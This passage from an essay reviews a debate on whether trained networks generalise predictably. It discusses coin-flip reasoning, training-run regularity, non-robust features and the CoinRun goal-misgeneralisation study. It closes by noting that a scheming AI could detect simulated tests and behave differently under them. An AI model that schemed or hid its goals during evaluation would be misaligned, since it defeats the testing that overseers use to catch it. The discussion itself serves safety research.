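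The critic illustrated the mistake with a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Nearly every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, but someone who has seen the flips can still be confident that it lands heads about 60 percent of the time. The number of wrong answers doesn't matter when the evidence makes most of them very unlikely.

The critic distinguished a regular world, where the AI that developers get depends on their data and architecture in ways people can study and learn, from a chaotic one, where it depends on accidents of the training process and repeating the same training could produce an AI with quite different goals. The critic thought the book leaned toward the chaotic view and that the evidence favored the regular one. In 2018, for example, researchers found that they could connect the results of separate training runs by continuous paths along which the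 network kept performing well. In 2022, others found that separately trained models had learned such similar internal representations that one model could use another's without further training. The critic added that if networks were unpredictable, the methods that turn language models into helpful assistants should not work at all.

The critic's opponent accepted that networks favor simple functions but didn't think this would make them generalize as people intend. The opponent argued that several simple functions may still fit the same data, and people don't know how to choose data that fit only the one they want. A network picks up every regularity in its data, including ones that people can't see, so its behavior could follow a simple pattern and still look bizarre to its makers. The critic had already mentioned examples of such patterns, the non-robust features that image networks use.

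The critic considered this a real but different problem, because it comes from particular patterns in the data, which researchers can look for, and not from an enormous number of possible AIs. The critic thought hidden patterns might even be an advantage for models trained mostly on human writing, because developers can collect more of the kind of text they value without defining what makes it valuable. The risk would grow as models acquired more of their abilities through reinforcement learning, where developers must specify the reward and may do so badly. The critic did not claim that anyone knew how to train a superhuman AI to have human values.

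The evidence on regularity is more mixed than either of them acknowledged. Plain ensembles failed because separately trained networks made the same mistakes, and the CoinRun agents moved to the right in run after run. But transformers trained on the same ambiguous sentences sometimes learned different grammar rules in different runs. A developer's systems might therefore generalize consistently on one task and unpredictably on another.

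CoinRun supports both sides of the exchange. The agent behaved about as regularly as the critic could wish, but it consistently pursued the wrong goal. Because the failure was regular, the researchers could reproduce it, work out its cause and greatly reduce it by changing a few levels. This worked because they could move the coin and watch what happened. The equivalent test for scheming would put an AI in a position where it could really take power, which no one can do safely. That situation can be simulated, but a capable schemer would have a reason to look for signs of a simulation. Researchers would therefore have to rely on regularities learned from cases they can test.
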